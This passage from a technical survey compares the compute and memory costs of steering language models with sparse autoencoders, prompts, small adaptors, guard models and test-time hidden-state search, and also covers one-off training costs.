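The store also shares GPU memory with everything else the server loads. Blum and colleagues ran five sparse autoencoders alongside Llama 3.1 70B. The autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, which reduced the number of requests the server could handle at once from 50 to about 35. Switching off the autoencoders' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the store raised it by another 20%. Steering along a single autoencoder feature avoids this problem because it needs only that feature's vector.

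### Compared with a longer prompt

A steering prompt also adds computation and memory use. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token in the context takes up 0.13 MB in the key-value cache, and attending to it takes about 0.5 million operations for every new token. A 200-token steering prompt therefore takes up 26 MB and adds about 105 million operations per generated token, an increase of 0.7%. The added arithmetic is over 30 times that of rank-4 LoReFT. The server must also process the 200 tokens once, but it can process them in parallel and reuse the result across conversations.

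A small adaptor requires less arithmetic than a prompt, but the 0.7% difference is smaller than the overhead of some steering software. Prompts also work with any server, but they use up some of the model's limited context.

Replacing a long prompt saves more computation than replacing a short one. Woo and colleagues found that adding 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of worked examples to a maths question made Llama 3.2 3B use 10 to 269 times as many operations to answer it and take 5 to 123 times as long to produce the first token. A server that stores the processed examples would avoid repeating much of this work.

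One method compares the attention part's output with and without examples in the prompt, and fits a linear map and a constant that predict the difference. It then folds both into the attention part's output matrix, so the model needs no more compute than it does for a prompt without examples. Accuracy on the maths questions averaged 70.3%, the same as with the examples in the prompt and up from 51.4% without them.

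Most of the improvement came from the linear map. On 12 classification tasks, the full method averaged 80.7%, compared with 78.6% for examples in the prompt and 73.5% for no examples. A constant vector alone averaged 72.8%, slightly worse than no examples. Neither version adds computation once folded into the model, so here dropping the linear map lost the improvement without saving any computation.

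### Other ways to control the output

An adaptor that acts only on the prompt adds no computation while the model generates its answer. Rank-4 LoReFT takes about 13 million operations per request when applied to four prompt tokens, compared with 630 million when applied to all 200 tokens of an answer. However, Bao and colleagues found that a vector applied only to the prompt needs its own training.

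A separate guard model, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content, has to process the text from scratch. If it is also an 8B model, it roughly doubles the arithmetic and needs another 16 GB of memory. It can read many tokens in parallel, so it doesn't double the delay. But if it has to approve an answer before the user sees any of it, the user must wait for the whole answer. Krishna and colleagues' safety modules instead reuse the main model's hidden states and add under 1% to the operations.

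Other methods search for a better hidden state while the model is writing. RE-Control, from 2024, trains a small network to predict from a hidden state how good the finished answer will be. At each token, it adjusts the state in several steps to raise that prediction. Suppose the network consists mainly of one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Each step then takes about 67 million operations, so 30 steps take 2 billion, or 13% of the model's own arithmetic. The steps must run one after another, so the added delay could be more than 13%. If the prediction were a quadratic function of the hidden state, each step would multiply the state by a fixed matrix and add a constant vector, and an engineer could combine all 30 steps into one in advance.

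### One-off costs

Training a simple adaptor takes little computation. Computing a difference in means from 250 pairs of texts takes 500 passes through the model, one per text. Zhu and Khalili's quadratic classifiers took about 1.5 seconds each to train on 256 examples at ranks up to 8, compared with 0.75 seconds for a linear one. Nelwan and Wicaksono's method needs much more preparation. For each trait and model, it takes 6,400 scored passes to measure the effect of steering each of 32 layers on 200 questions. Finding the best pair of fixed layer sets by trying every combination of three layers would take 992,000 scored passes.

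Networks that turn written requests into adaptors take more compute to train, but they only have to be trained once. On Gemma 2 9B, training took 4 hours on one H200 GPU for DIAL, 19 for FLAS and 102 for HyperSteer. DIAL also needs no sample answers, so another model doesn't have to write them.

For a single vector, choosing the strength can take more work than computing the vector. AxBench tests 14 strengths on ten instructions, which takes 140 graded answers per concept. Woo and colleagues tried 11 strengths on 100 questions, which took 1,100 answers per task. Bao and colleagues' joint training avoids this search.
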